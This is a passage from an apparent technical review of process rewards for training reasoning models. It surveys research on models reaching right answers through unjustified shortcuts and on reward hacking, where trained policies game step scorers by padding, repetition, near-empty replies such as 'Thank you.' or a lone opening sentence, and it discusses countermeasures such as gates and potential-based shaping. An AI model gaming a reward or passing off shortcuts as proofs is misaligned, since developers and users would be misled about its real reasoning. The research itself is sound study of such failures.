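(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

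Claude found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and declared the pair unique. The answer, one pair, is right, but those failures don't rule out every other pair. A short proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and the product of these bounds is 32ab. The equation holds only if the two terms within each factor are equal, so 2a = 1 and b = 1.

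In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts like this on a much larger scale. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, some at olympiad level and others from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. A solution counts as "hacked" if it reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut that experts wouldn't accept as a way of solving the problem. The main shortcuts are numerical search, enumeration, extrapolating a pattern from a few cases, guessing a formula and guessing the answer.

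In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, as the problem required. But it never calculated the percentages for other thallium salts, such as the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), so its conclusion didn't follow from what it had written.

But a shortcut in this sense can be a valid step. Another problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to find their approximate size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it bypasses the number theory they think the problem should test. Yet a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer is correct. A developer who wants valid reasoning would have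 no reason to penalize this solution, although an examiner who wants to test number theory might.

To measure how often models take shortcuts, the team first had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions without knowing an automatic auditor's classifications. The team then built a judge that flags shortcuts by majority vote of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. If one of these models wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must find a shortcut for the judge to flag it. The judge matched the experts' labels on 75% of the labeled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and flagged 17% of the solutions they had considered clean.

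The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These shares include solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with right answers matter more for outcome rewards. Among them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest flagged share, at 8.2%, and GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, had the highest, at 44.1%. The share was 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini's low figure may partly reflect the stricter rule for flagging the judges' own solutions.

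Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the judge misses more than it wrongly flags. That doesn't follow from the error rates alone. If they held everywhere and the true rate were p, the judge would flag

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

of the solutions, which is more than p whenever p is below about 30%. A flagged share of 20% would correspond to a true rate of only about 7%. The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the judge flagged almost nothing, and it may be lower on ordinary solutions than in the labeled sample, which deliberately included many suspicious ones. A separate correction, based on an earlier version of the judge, did raise the estimates in all three subjects. The rates may well be too low, then, but they are not guaranteed minimums.

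Checking steps one by one would not have found the same problems. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker modeled on ProcessBench on 226 correct answers. It found no error in 15% of the solutions with shortcuts, which can happen because a shortcut such as a numerical search may have no mistake in any step. It also reported errors in 53% of the solutions without shortcuts, since a sound derivation can include a slip that doesn't affect the result.

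The team also told the models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both right and free of flagged shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the models also produced fewer sound solutions.

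Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, because a model can earn the reward by guessing but not by giving up. They didn't train any models to test this, and their comparison of successive model versions gives mixed evidence. Shortcuts became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, and from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, but more common again in Opus 4.8. If outcome rewards do encourage shortcuts, other parts of training seem able to offset the effect.

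### Scoring attempts against a rubric

Mang and colleagues tried to reduce flawed reasoning by changing the reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric covering the strategy, the calculations, the links between steps and the conclusion. Each rubric had to allow any valid method and state what a complete argument needs. The team gave Gemini an example that asks for a proof that four points form a square. Showing only that the sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could still be a rhombus.

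Gemini then scored sample attempts against the rubrics, and the team trained another 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. In the last stage of its training, this scorer received a reward of

1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10,

so predicting 7 when Gemini had given 9 earned 0.8. The finished scorer was better at spotting flawed right answers than an open PRM, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.38. Even so, 17.6% of the right answers to which it gave full marks were flawed.

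The policy's reward was the rubric score divided by ten, which replaced the outcome reward. The team measured the effect with Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gets the right answer. Verified Pass@N counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. On AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training, while ordinary Pass@1024 was about 58% and 84%, respectively. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the verified gain is about eleven problems. Attempts with miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions with more checks. On the reflected-point problem, for instance, it correctly proved that two rounds cancel out, then made a sign error while verifying its answer.

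The verifier behind these results was again Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores for training the reward model. A policy that had learned to score well with Gemini might therefore look better than it was. The human labels partly ease this concern. Gemini agreed with people on 88% of 859 solutions with right answers, and it wrongly rejected about the same share of sound solutions from both models (16% after outcome training and 17% after rubric training). The paper says that Gemini makes very few false rejections, but its own counts contradict this, since people judged 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini rejected to be sound.

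Accepting a flawed solution matters more for Pass@1024 than rejecting a valid one, because one wrongly accepted attempt is enough to count a problem as solved. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people had judged flawed, or 3%. If a problem has 50 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and Gemini's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Both verified scores may therefore be too high. But eight of the nine mistakes favored the outcome-trained model, so correcting for them would probably widen the gap.

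The human labels also suggest a smaller improvement than the 71% figure. People found flaws in 38% of the right answers after outcome training and 33% (153 of 457) after rubric training. If they saw the same number of attempts from each model, rubric training mainly increased the number of sound solutions, from 251 to 304, and barely changed the number of flawed ones. The 71% figure also excludes attempts that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct them. Training on rubric scores could move flawed attempts into that group, which would lower the count without improving the reasoning.

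Writing the rubrics takes a model that can already solve the problems, and the team discarded problems that Gemini got wrong. *AutoRubric* (2026) builds rubrics from steps that recur in the policy's own successful attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model. It combines the rubric reward with an outcome reward. As with implicit rewards, an unjustified step such as "by symmetry" could earn credit if it is common in those attempts.

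Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, compare its right and wrong solutions, and write a rubric of expected steps, common mistakes and optional insights. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric for this problem lists three expected steps and one common mistake, dropping the 2.

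A language model then decides which items apply to an attempt and which step each belongs to. The expected steps share a total of 0.8 points, and the common mistakes share a penalty of 1. An attempt that multiplies the equations in step 1 but loses the 2 in step 2 therefore gets about +0.27 for step 1 and −1 for step 2. The method compares the score d of step k with the scores of step k in the other attempts, and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage A_i:

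A_i,k = A_i + (d_i,k − mean of d_k) / standard deviation of d_k.

Unlike Mang and colleagues' reward, this can penalize a bad step without penalizing the good steps around it. But it matches steps by number, so it may compare one attempt's algebra with another's introduction. It also relies on the judge to match each item to the right step, and the judge chose the same step as human annotators only 81% of the time.

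On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 attempts (46.7%) had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) for a method that gives each attempt a single rubric score. Right answers with at least one wrong step fell from two to zero, too small a change to show that the first method prevents them.

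## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please a step scorer?

A step scorer can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor source of rewards. ProcessBench and similar tests use fixed solutions, but a policy in training changes in response to the scores, so it produces more of any kind of text that the scorer overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without any improvement at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a policy toward text that was rare in the scorer's training data and whose score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

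Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open PRMs on finished solutions and as the only reward in training. One was the PRM that the Qwen team released in January 2025, which looks for the first wrong step. Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The other PRMs, from the Skywork-o1 series, estimate the chance of success, so they used the score for the last step instead.

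### Edits to finished solutions

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and the team checked that the edits had the intended effect. Four kinds of edit change only the wording or its order, while the other four damage the argument or its connection to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter scorer of each type.

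| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changes either scorer's scores, as a developer would want. The damaging edits have much less consistent effects. When a question is edited to put Jeff's workplace 8 miles away but the solution still uses the original 3, the Qwen scorer usually lowers its score. The Skywork scorer's average drop is only about half as large as Qwen's.

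The two scorers differ most on unfounded assumptions. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 to the solution of a remainder problem and left the rest unchanged. The Qwen scorer penalizes most such steps heavily. The Skywork scorer mostly lets them pass, which is partly defensible because it judges a step by the chance of reaching a right answer, and an assumption that the solution never uses hardly affects that chance.

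These averages combine very different results. The Qwen scorer lowered the scores of some solutions with inserted assumptions by almost a full point and left others nearly unchanged. Some of the latter may have contained an error before the edit, in which case their scores were already low and could not fall much.

The paper's results conflict for solutions paired with the wrong question. According to its text, the Skywork scorer reliably penalizes these solutions, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen scorer largely misses the mismatch. But the paper's table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which scorer handles this case better.

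Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers, but their edits support the weaker claim that the scorers detect some errors and each has gaps a policy could find. Changing a number in the question leaves the solution as fluent as before, so a pure fluency detector wouldn't lower its score by 0.85. The team also used gradients to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions, which worked much better against a small scorer than against larger ones.

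### Training on step scores alone

To see whether ordinary training would find such gaps, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward was the PRM's score for the whole attempt.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy never got above 4%, or about one of the 30 problems, even as the attempts became more elaborate.

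With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every attempt was the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for mistakes does not mark it down. The policy also stopped learning, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts and these were identical.

The Skywork result is harder to interpret, because the policy might have learned to reason somewhat better without reaching the right answers. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on problems from AIME 2025, which they hadn't used in training. The untrained policy's attempts scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. The team then reworded the trained policy's attempts while keeping their mathematical content, and the average fell to 0.472. This divides the gain into two parts:

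- total gain: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395
- lost after rewording: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169, or 43% of the gain
- kept after rewording: 0.472 − 0.246 = 0.226, or 57% of the gain

The team attributes the 43% to style and the rest to content. The drop is much larger than the 0.02 drop from rewording finished solutions, although that figure comes from the larger Skywork scorer. A scorer can apparently be insensitive to style in ordinary solutions and still respond to it in attempts that a policy has optimized for a high score.

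The exact share due to style is less certain, because rewording might also have lowered the untrained policy's scores, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. If rewording lowered them by 0.02, the share would be 0.149/0.395, or about 38%. The remaining "content" gain isn't necessarily better reasoning either. A reworded attempt keeps the same sequence of steps, the same calculations and often a similar length, any of which could raise the score without improving the reasoning. Since accuracy hardly moved, at least some of this gain probably came from those features.

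The training runs were also a severe test, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost none of the AIME problems and so had little chance of raising its reward by finding right answers. The runs show that the reward can rise enormously without any improvement in accuracy, but not that this must happen with a stronger policy or easier problems. They also had no outcome reward, which would have given a right answer an advantage over the empty sentence whenever a group contained both. But on problems this hard for the policy, most groups would contain no right answer, and differences in reward within those groups would again come only from the step scores.

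### Turning step scores into a reward

The two policies failed in different ways partly because the team combined the step scores differently. Suppose one scorer judges whether steps are correct in the earlier problem of finding the largest product of two numbers that add up to 10. It gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the three steps of a sound solution, and 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60 to the three steps of the "by symmetry" solution. It gives 0.95 to a sentence restating that the numbers add up to 10, and 0.98 to an opening sentence that announces a solution.

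A different scorer estimates the chance of a right answer. Its estimate is 0.25 at the start and 1.00 at the end of either complete solution, and restatements and announcements don't change it. The three common ways of combining scores then give these rewards:

| Attempt | Sum of correctness scores | Minimum of correctness scores | Total change in estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 2.70 | 0.85 | +0.75 |
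| Sound solution with ten restatements | 12.20 | 0.85 | +0.75 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "By symmetry" solution | 1.85 | 0.30 | +0.75 |

The sum strongly favors the padded solution, while the minimum favors the opening sentence. The change in estimated success favors neither, but it rewards the unjustified solution as much as the sound one.

### Sums pay for padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO, adding the scores of all its steps to an outcome reward. Their PRM was trained on hard labels, with eight continuations per step. A pointless step usually gets a positive label because it does no harm.

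The policy's attempts filled up with short, useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern." (score 0.98), "Find known numbers." (0.97) and, a little later, "Solve." (0.93). Later steps were just one word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The attempt's total score was 146.42.

A right answer added only 5 to the reward. Even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps would add more, so the outcome reward couldn't prevent the padding. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, while training on the outcome reward alone raised it to 30.6%. Normalizing the step scores, as Shao and colleagues had done, only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

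Neither averaging the step scores nor subtracting a fixed penalty per step solves the problem. Averaging still rewards padding with easy steps. In the example above, ten restatements raise the average from 0.90 to 0.94. A fixed penalty fails if a padding step scores higher than the penalty. When Gao and colleagues added repetition to finished solutions, they found cases under each rule where the repetitive version scored higher.

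They had more success with a rule they call Clip. It subtracts a threshold η from each step score and sets any positive result to zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, a restatement that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.85 gets −0.05. Padding therefore can't raise the total. But an empty attempt also gets 0, so training with this rule needs an outcome reward to encourage solving the problem.

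Sums can also cause the opposite problem if wrong steps have negative scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, investigated why PRMs had often disappointed in training, to the point that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They give an example in which a policy has to rotate a complex number. It wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, with an error in the fifth of the nine. The scores were:

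0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

Under the sum rule, each reasoning step's value is its own score plus all later scores. The first planning step therefore gets +2.54, while the step with the error gets −1.07. Training on these values makes planning more likely and attempts at a solution less likely. The policy learned to plan without solving the problem, and training collapsed after 25 training steps. An outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%.

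Repetition can raise a reward even when the reward is not a sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses, criticize them and choose the better one. A separate language model measured how closely these critiques matched those of human reviewers. The team first used recall, the share of the human points that the trained model had also made. The trained model then produced far too many critiques, since extra ones could raise recall but never lower it.

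The team then switched to F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's own points match. During long training runs, the model began to repeat its critiques. Its responses became extremely long and its process reward rose, while its outcome reward for choosing the better response fell.

A small calculation suggests how repetition could work. Suppose the human reviewer made two points, and the model makes one that matches and one that doesn't. Half of its points match and it covers half of the human ones, so F1 is 0.5. If it states the matching point four times and the judge counts every copy, four of its five points match. F1 rises to

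2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62,

although the model has said nothing new. This would be enough to earn the process reward, which the team paid only when F1 was above 0.5. They changed the judge's instructions so that it first checked for repeated arguments.

### The minimum pays for saying nothing

Cheng and colleagues propose using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Developers often rank finished solutions this way because one bad step can ruin an argument. In training, the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, the method uses exponential weights to approximate the lowest score smoothly, much like the approximation in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

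In the rotation example, every step now gets negative credit. The fifth step, where the first error occurs, gets the lowest value, −0.32. The policy no longer has an incentive to stop after planning.

This made training much more stable. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with only PRM scores raised its average accuracy on the five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. The model trained on problems from the harder levels of MATH, which it could already solve fairly often. Step scores alone can therefore improve a policy, at least for a while, under more favorable conditions than those in *Reward Under Attack*. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, and finding that version requires problems with known answers.

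By step 270, the policy was exploiting the minimum rule too. Accuracy dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising, because the policy had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that relied only on the PRM. They attribute it to the scorer judging each step without seeing the next, so it can't detect that the solution stops there. "Thank you." contains no error as a first step, but it is useless as a complete solution. The same explanation fits the collapse with the Qwen scorer in *Reward Under Attack*, which also used the minimum.

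Giving the policy an outcome reward on 10% of the problems prevented this failure. An empty reply always fails an answer check, so even occasional checks make empty replies a poor general strategy. Detecting subtler tricks may take more checks.

How attempts are compared within a group also matters. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward per step, which penalized attempts with more steps. The policy learned to put everything into a single, very long step, so the scorer had no separate steps to judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists too few steps, reasoning without solving, and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

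Some failures get past both checks. In another run, the team doubled the weight of the process reward while keeping the outcome reward on some problems. At step 361, a few of the attempts that the answer check accepted were extremely repetitive. Rewards and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Treating such attempts as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

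### Paying only for progress

The padding problem is older than language models. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how a developer can add rewards that guide a learner without changing which behavior is best. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for arriving. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than it would by arriving.

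Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm that their simulated bicycle circled its starting point. They had rewarded it for moving toward the goal without penalizing it for moving away.

The solution is to charge for backward moves what forward moves earn. In general, the developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

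F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The factor γ discounts later rewards and equals 1 if they count in full. Suppose γ is 1 and each position is worth 3 points more than the one behind it. A forward move now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as before the developer added anything.

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a sequence of n moves:

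[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))] = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

Such a sum is called telescoping. Only the beginning and the end matter, so detours earn nothing extra. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, by Ng and colleagues, proves that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. It also shows that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

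For a language model, a natural potential is the estimated chance of a right answer. A restatement leaves the estimate unchanged and earns nothing, however often the policy repeats it. With no discounting, every attempt must also end at the same potential, usually zero. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the outcome reward alone determines which attempts are best. Alternatively, the developer can replace the final estimate with the result of the outcome check, 1 or 0. The changes in potential then sum to the outcome reward minus Φ(s₀), and an attempt that stops after its opening sentence gets −0.25 instead of 0.

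If the final value is instead the scorer's own estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, because the policy can earn reward by ending on text that the scorer rates too highly. The Skywork run in *Reward Under Attack* in effect tested this case. Its reward was the last step's estimated chance of success, which differs from the total change in the estimate only by the starting estimate. All attempts at a problem share that starting estimate, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. The rule prevented the policy from collecting reward for each extra step, but not from inflating the final estimate.

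Gao and colleagues use a telescoping rule with the opposite sign, called Delta. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the final step earns no process reward. For a four-step solution whose first three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to the first score, 0.9. The rewards from any step but the last onward add up to that step's score, however many steps follow, so a step gets no credit for padding that comes after it. An easy step can still get more credit than a harder and more useful one. Combined with Clip and the outcome reward, Delta stopped the collapse and brought accuracy on MATH to 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from outcome reward alone.

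In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of success, in addition to the outcome reward. In their example, a step merely restates the question, and a strong model can solve the problem 99% of the time both before and after it. A reward based on the estimate itself would give this step 0.99, while a reward based on the change would give it zero.

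The estimate also depends on the prover, Setlur and colleagues' name for the model that would finish the solution. If the prover is the policy itself, measuring progress changes only the size of the update, because outcome training already favors steps according to how much they improve the policy's own chances. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one almost never does, so with either one the estimate changes little from step to step. The most useful prover, which may be weaker than the policy, is one whose success depends on the steps that the policy finds difficult.

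Their method uses the idea behind the 1999 result but lacks its full guarantee. In their update, a step gets credit for its own progress but not for later changes, so the changes don't cancel as they do in the telescoping sum. A policy could therefore learn to favor steps that help the prover more than they help the policy itself. The outcome reward counteracts this, but how strongly depends on the relative weights.

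Rewarding each step for how much it raises the chance of a right answer gives a policy little reason to justify its steps, even if the estimates of that chance are perfect. For example, if writing "by symmetry" has already raised the chance to 95%, a line that supplies the missing proof can earn at most 0.05.

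## What changes when steps earn credit only if the final answer is right?

An outcome gate pays the process reward only when an attempt passes the outcome check. The policy can then no longer make up for a wrong answer with well-rated steps, as it could when Gao and colleagues simply added step scores to the outcome reward. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, built such a gate for programming. Their model writes out its reasoning and then a program, and it receives the reward

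R = format + outcome + [outcome = 1] × process.

The format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout, and the outcome reward is 1 if the program passes every test. The process reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. Square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted attempt therefore earns 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes. The process reward covers the reasoning as a whole, so the policy can't collect it again by adding steps.

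### A scorer trained on improved and degraded reasoning

To train the scorer, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write the reasoning for a programming problem and then rewrite it in two ways. In the improved version, the model corrected mistakes, removed redundant steps or filled in missing ones. In the degraded version, it introduced flaws such as a false statement, an irrelevant detour or a jump to a conclusion. This gave three pairs for each problem: improved and original, original and degraded, and improved and degraded. The scorer learned to give the better member of each pair a higher score s by minimizing

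loss = −log σ(s_better − s_worse),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 if the better version leads by 2.

One of the degradations removes an intermediate step but may leave the conclusion correct, so the training data include unjustified steps like "by symmetry". But flaws deliberately inserted by a model may be easier to spot than those that arise naturally. Fan and colleagues also built a human-checked test of 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, in which the flaws occurred naturally. Their 7-billion-parameter scorer rated the sound reasoning higher in 62.6% of the pairs, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 50% for guessing.

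Even 62.6% may overstate the scorer's accuracy, because the same 32-billion-parameter model wrote both the training pairs and the test solutions. When a second model wrote half of the training pairs, accuracy fell to 55.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to greater variation in style, which makes differences in quality harder to learn. The drop could also mean that the scorer had partly learned patterns specific to the first model's writing.

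### One group with and without the gate

Suppose the policy makes four well-formatted attempts at a problem:

- a sound solution with the right answer and a process score of 0.9;
- a solution with an unjustified jump, the right answer and a score of 0.8;
- a fluent solution with a wrong answer and a score of 0.9;
- a clumsy solution with a wrong answer and a score of 0.2.

Without the gate, their rewards are 2.9, 2.8, 1.9 and 1.2, with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.696. With the gate, both wrong attempts get 1, so the mean is 1.925 and the standard deviation 0.926. GRPO then gives these advantages:

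| Reward | Sound, right | Jump, right | Fluent, wrong | Clumsy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Outcome + process, no gate | +1.01 | +0.86 | −0.43 | −1.44 |
| Outcome + process, gated | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In this group, even the ungated sum discourages the fluent failure, though less than half as strongly as the gate does. When right answers are rarer, the ungated sum can encourage it instead. If the second attempt had been another clumsy failure with a score of 0.2, the fluent failure would have scored slightly above the group's average without the gate. Its advantage would have been +0.14, so training would have made its text more likely. With the gate, its advantage would have been −0.58.

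The difference is greatest when every attempt fails. If the four process scores stay the same but all the answers are wrong, the advantages without the gate are +0.69, +0.34, +0.69 and −1.71. The policy then learns to write more like the wrong attempts with higher process scores, however small the weight of the process score. With the gate, all four rewards are 1, so all four advantages are zero.

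When every attempt in a group is wrong, the gate protects the policy, but only because the policy learns nothing from that group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that a gate stopped an agent from earning rewards for good behavior while its results got worse. This worked because the outcome measure gave partial credit, so many attempts kept at least part of their process reward. On a task where nearly every attempt scores zero, the gate would block almost all of the process reward. The advice for such tasks is to train on worked examples first, give partial credit or start with easier problems. The next section covers methods that try to learn from the failed attempts themselves.

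### Does the gate help in practice?

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model and tested it on nine sets of problems. On average, it solved 50.4% before this training, 54.9% after GRPO with only the format and outcome rewards, and 58.5% after GRPO with the gated process reward added. The gated version did at least as well as the outcome-only version on all nine sets. Its responses were also 23.4% shorter on average on one benchmark, so the gain didn't come from writing longer responses.

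The size of the gain is less certain, because the average weights every test set equally and almost half of the extra 3.6 points come from two small sets. The percentages for these two are consistent with sets of 41 and 53 problems, which would mean the gated version solved four more problems in one and three more in the other. The same scorer, trained only on programming problems, also helped a mathematics model. The model's average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, with no change on MATH problems.

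These results reflect both the process score and the gate. To test the gate itself, Fan and colleagues compared it with the ungated sum over the first 500 training steps. Without the gate, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while the share of problems solved stagnated. With it, the process score rose slowly and the policy kept improving. They also tried a soft gate, which multiplies the process score by the share of tests that the program passes. It did better than the ungated sum but worse than the strict gate.

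A comparison in mathematics points the same way but rests on very few problems. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, used a language model to rate the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. A wrong attempt earned nothing and a right one earned

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, rating / 4).

The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems with this strict gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 of the 46 problems left after 105 of the dataset's 151 were used for training. A more informative result is that 34.2% of wrong attempts were rated at least 3 when there was no gate. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a language model checked outcomes by comparing each attempt with a reference solution, and it could also make mistakes.

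*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes what can happen without a gate in a very different task, video editing. The agent received a process reward with a fixed weight in addition to the outcome reward. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising, but the outcome reward had begun to fall. The agent kept gathering evidence without committing to a result, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four types of task, the agent then did about as well as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. Like a gate, such a schedule ultimately gives the outcome priority, but someone has to choose the right time to switch.

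### A right answer still covers an unjustified step

The gate worked as intended on the two wrong attempts in the example, but it barely separated the two with correct answers. The solution with the unjustified jump got an advantage of +0.95 and the sound solution got +1.05, partly because the scorer rated them almost equally. But even if the scorer had given the jump a score of 0, that solution's advantage would still have been +0.35, because the outcome reward alone would have put it above the group's average.

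A low process score can make a right answer's advantage negative only if enough of the other attempts do well. If three of the four answers are right, with process scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the right answer that scored 0 gets an advantage of −0.26. The gate therefore discourages miracle steps and other bad reasoning more strongly as the policy improves, provided the scorer can recognize them.

Data from Fan and colleagues show how little a passed test can reveal about the reasoning. They sampled 44,000 solutions to programming problems, had GPT-4o-mini judge the reasoning, and dropped those in which the program didn't follow the stated plan. Of the 8,184 remaining programs that passed all tests, 5,051, or 62%, came with flawed reasoning. Among the programs that failed, the share was 66%. Fan and colleagues emphasize that the association between sound reasoning and working programs is highly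 significant. With more than 33,000 programs, though, even a small difference would be, and four percentage points is a small difference. (The judge agreed with people on 91 of 100 solutions.)

A developer could give the process score more weight relative to the answer. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, do this for models that reason about images. Their reward is

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match × (1 + 0.15 × consistent).

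Here "right" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. "Match" is the share of the attempt's steps whose results agree with those in a reference solution, and "consistent" is 1 if the last step's result equals the reported answer. A well-formatted attempt with a right answer earns 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if all of them match and the answer is consistent.

A right answer with a process score of 0 earns two thirds of the maximum under ReCode's rule and less than a third under this one. But the weights matter much less than the scores. If the two right attempts in the example had match values of 0.9 and 0.8 and consistent answers, their advantages would be +1.09 and +0.91.

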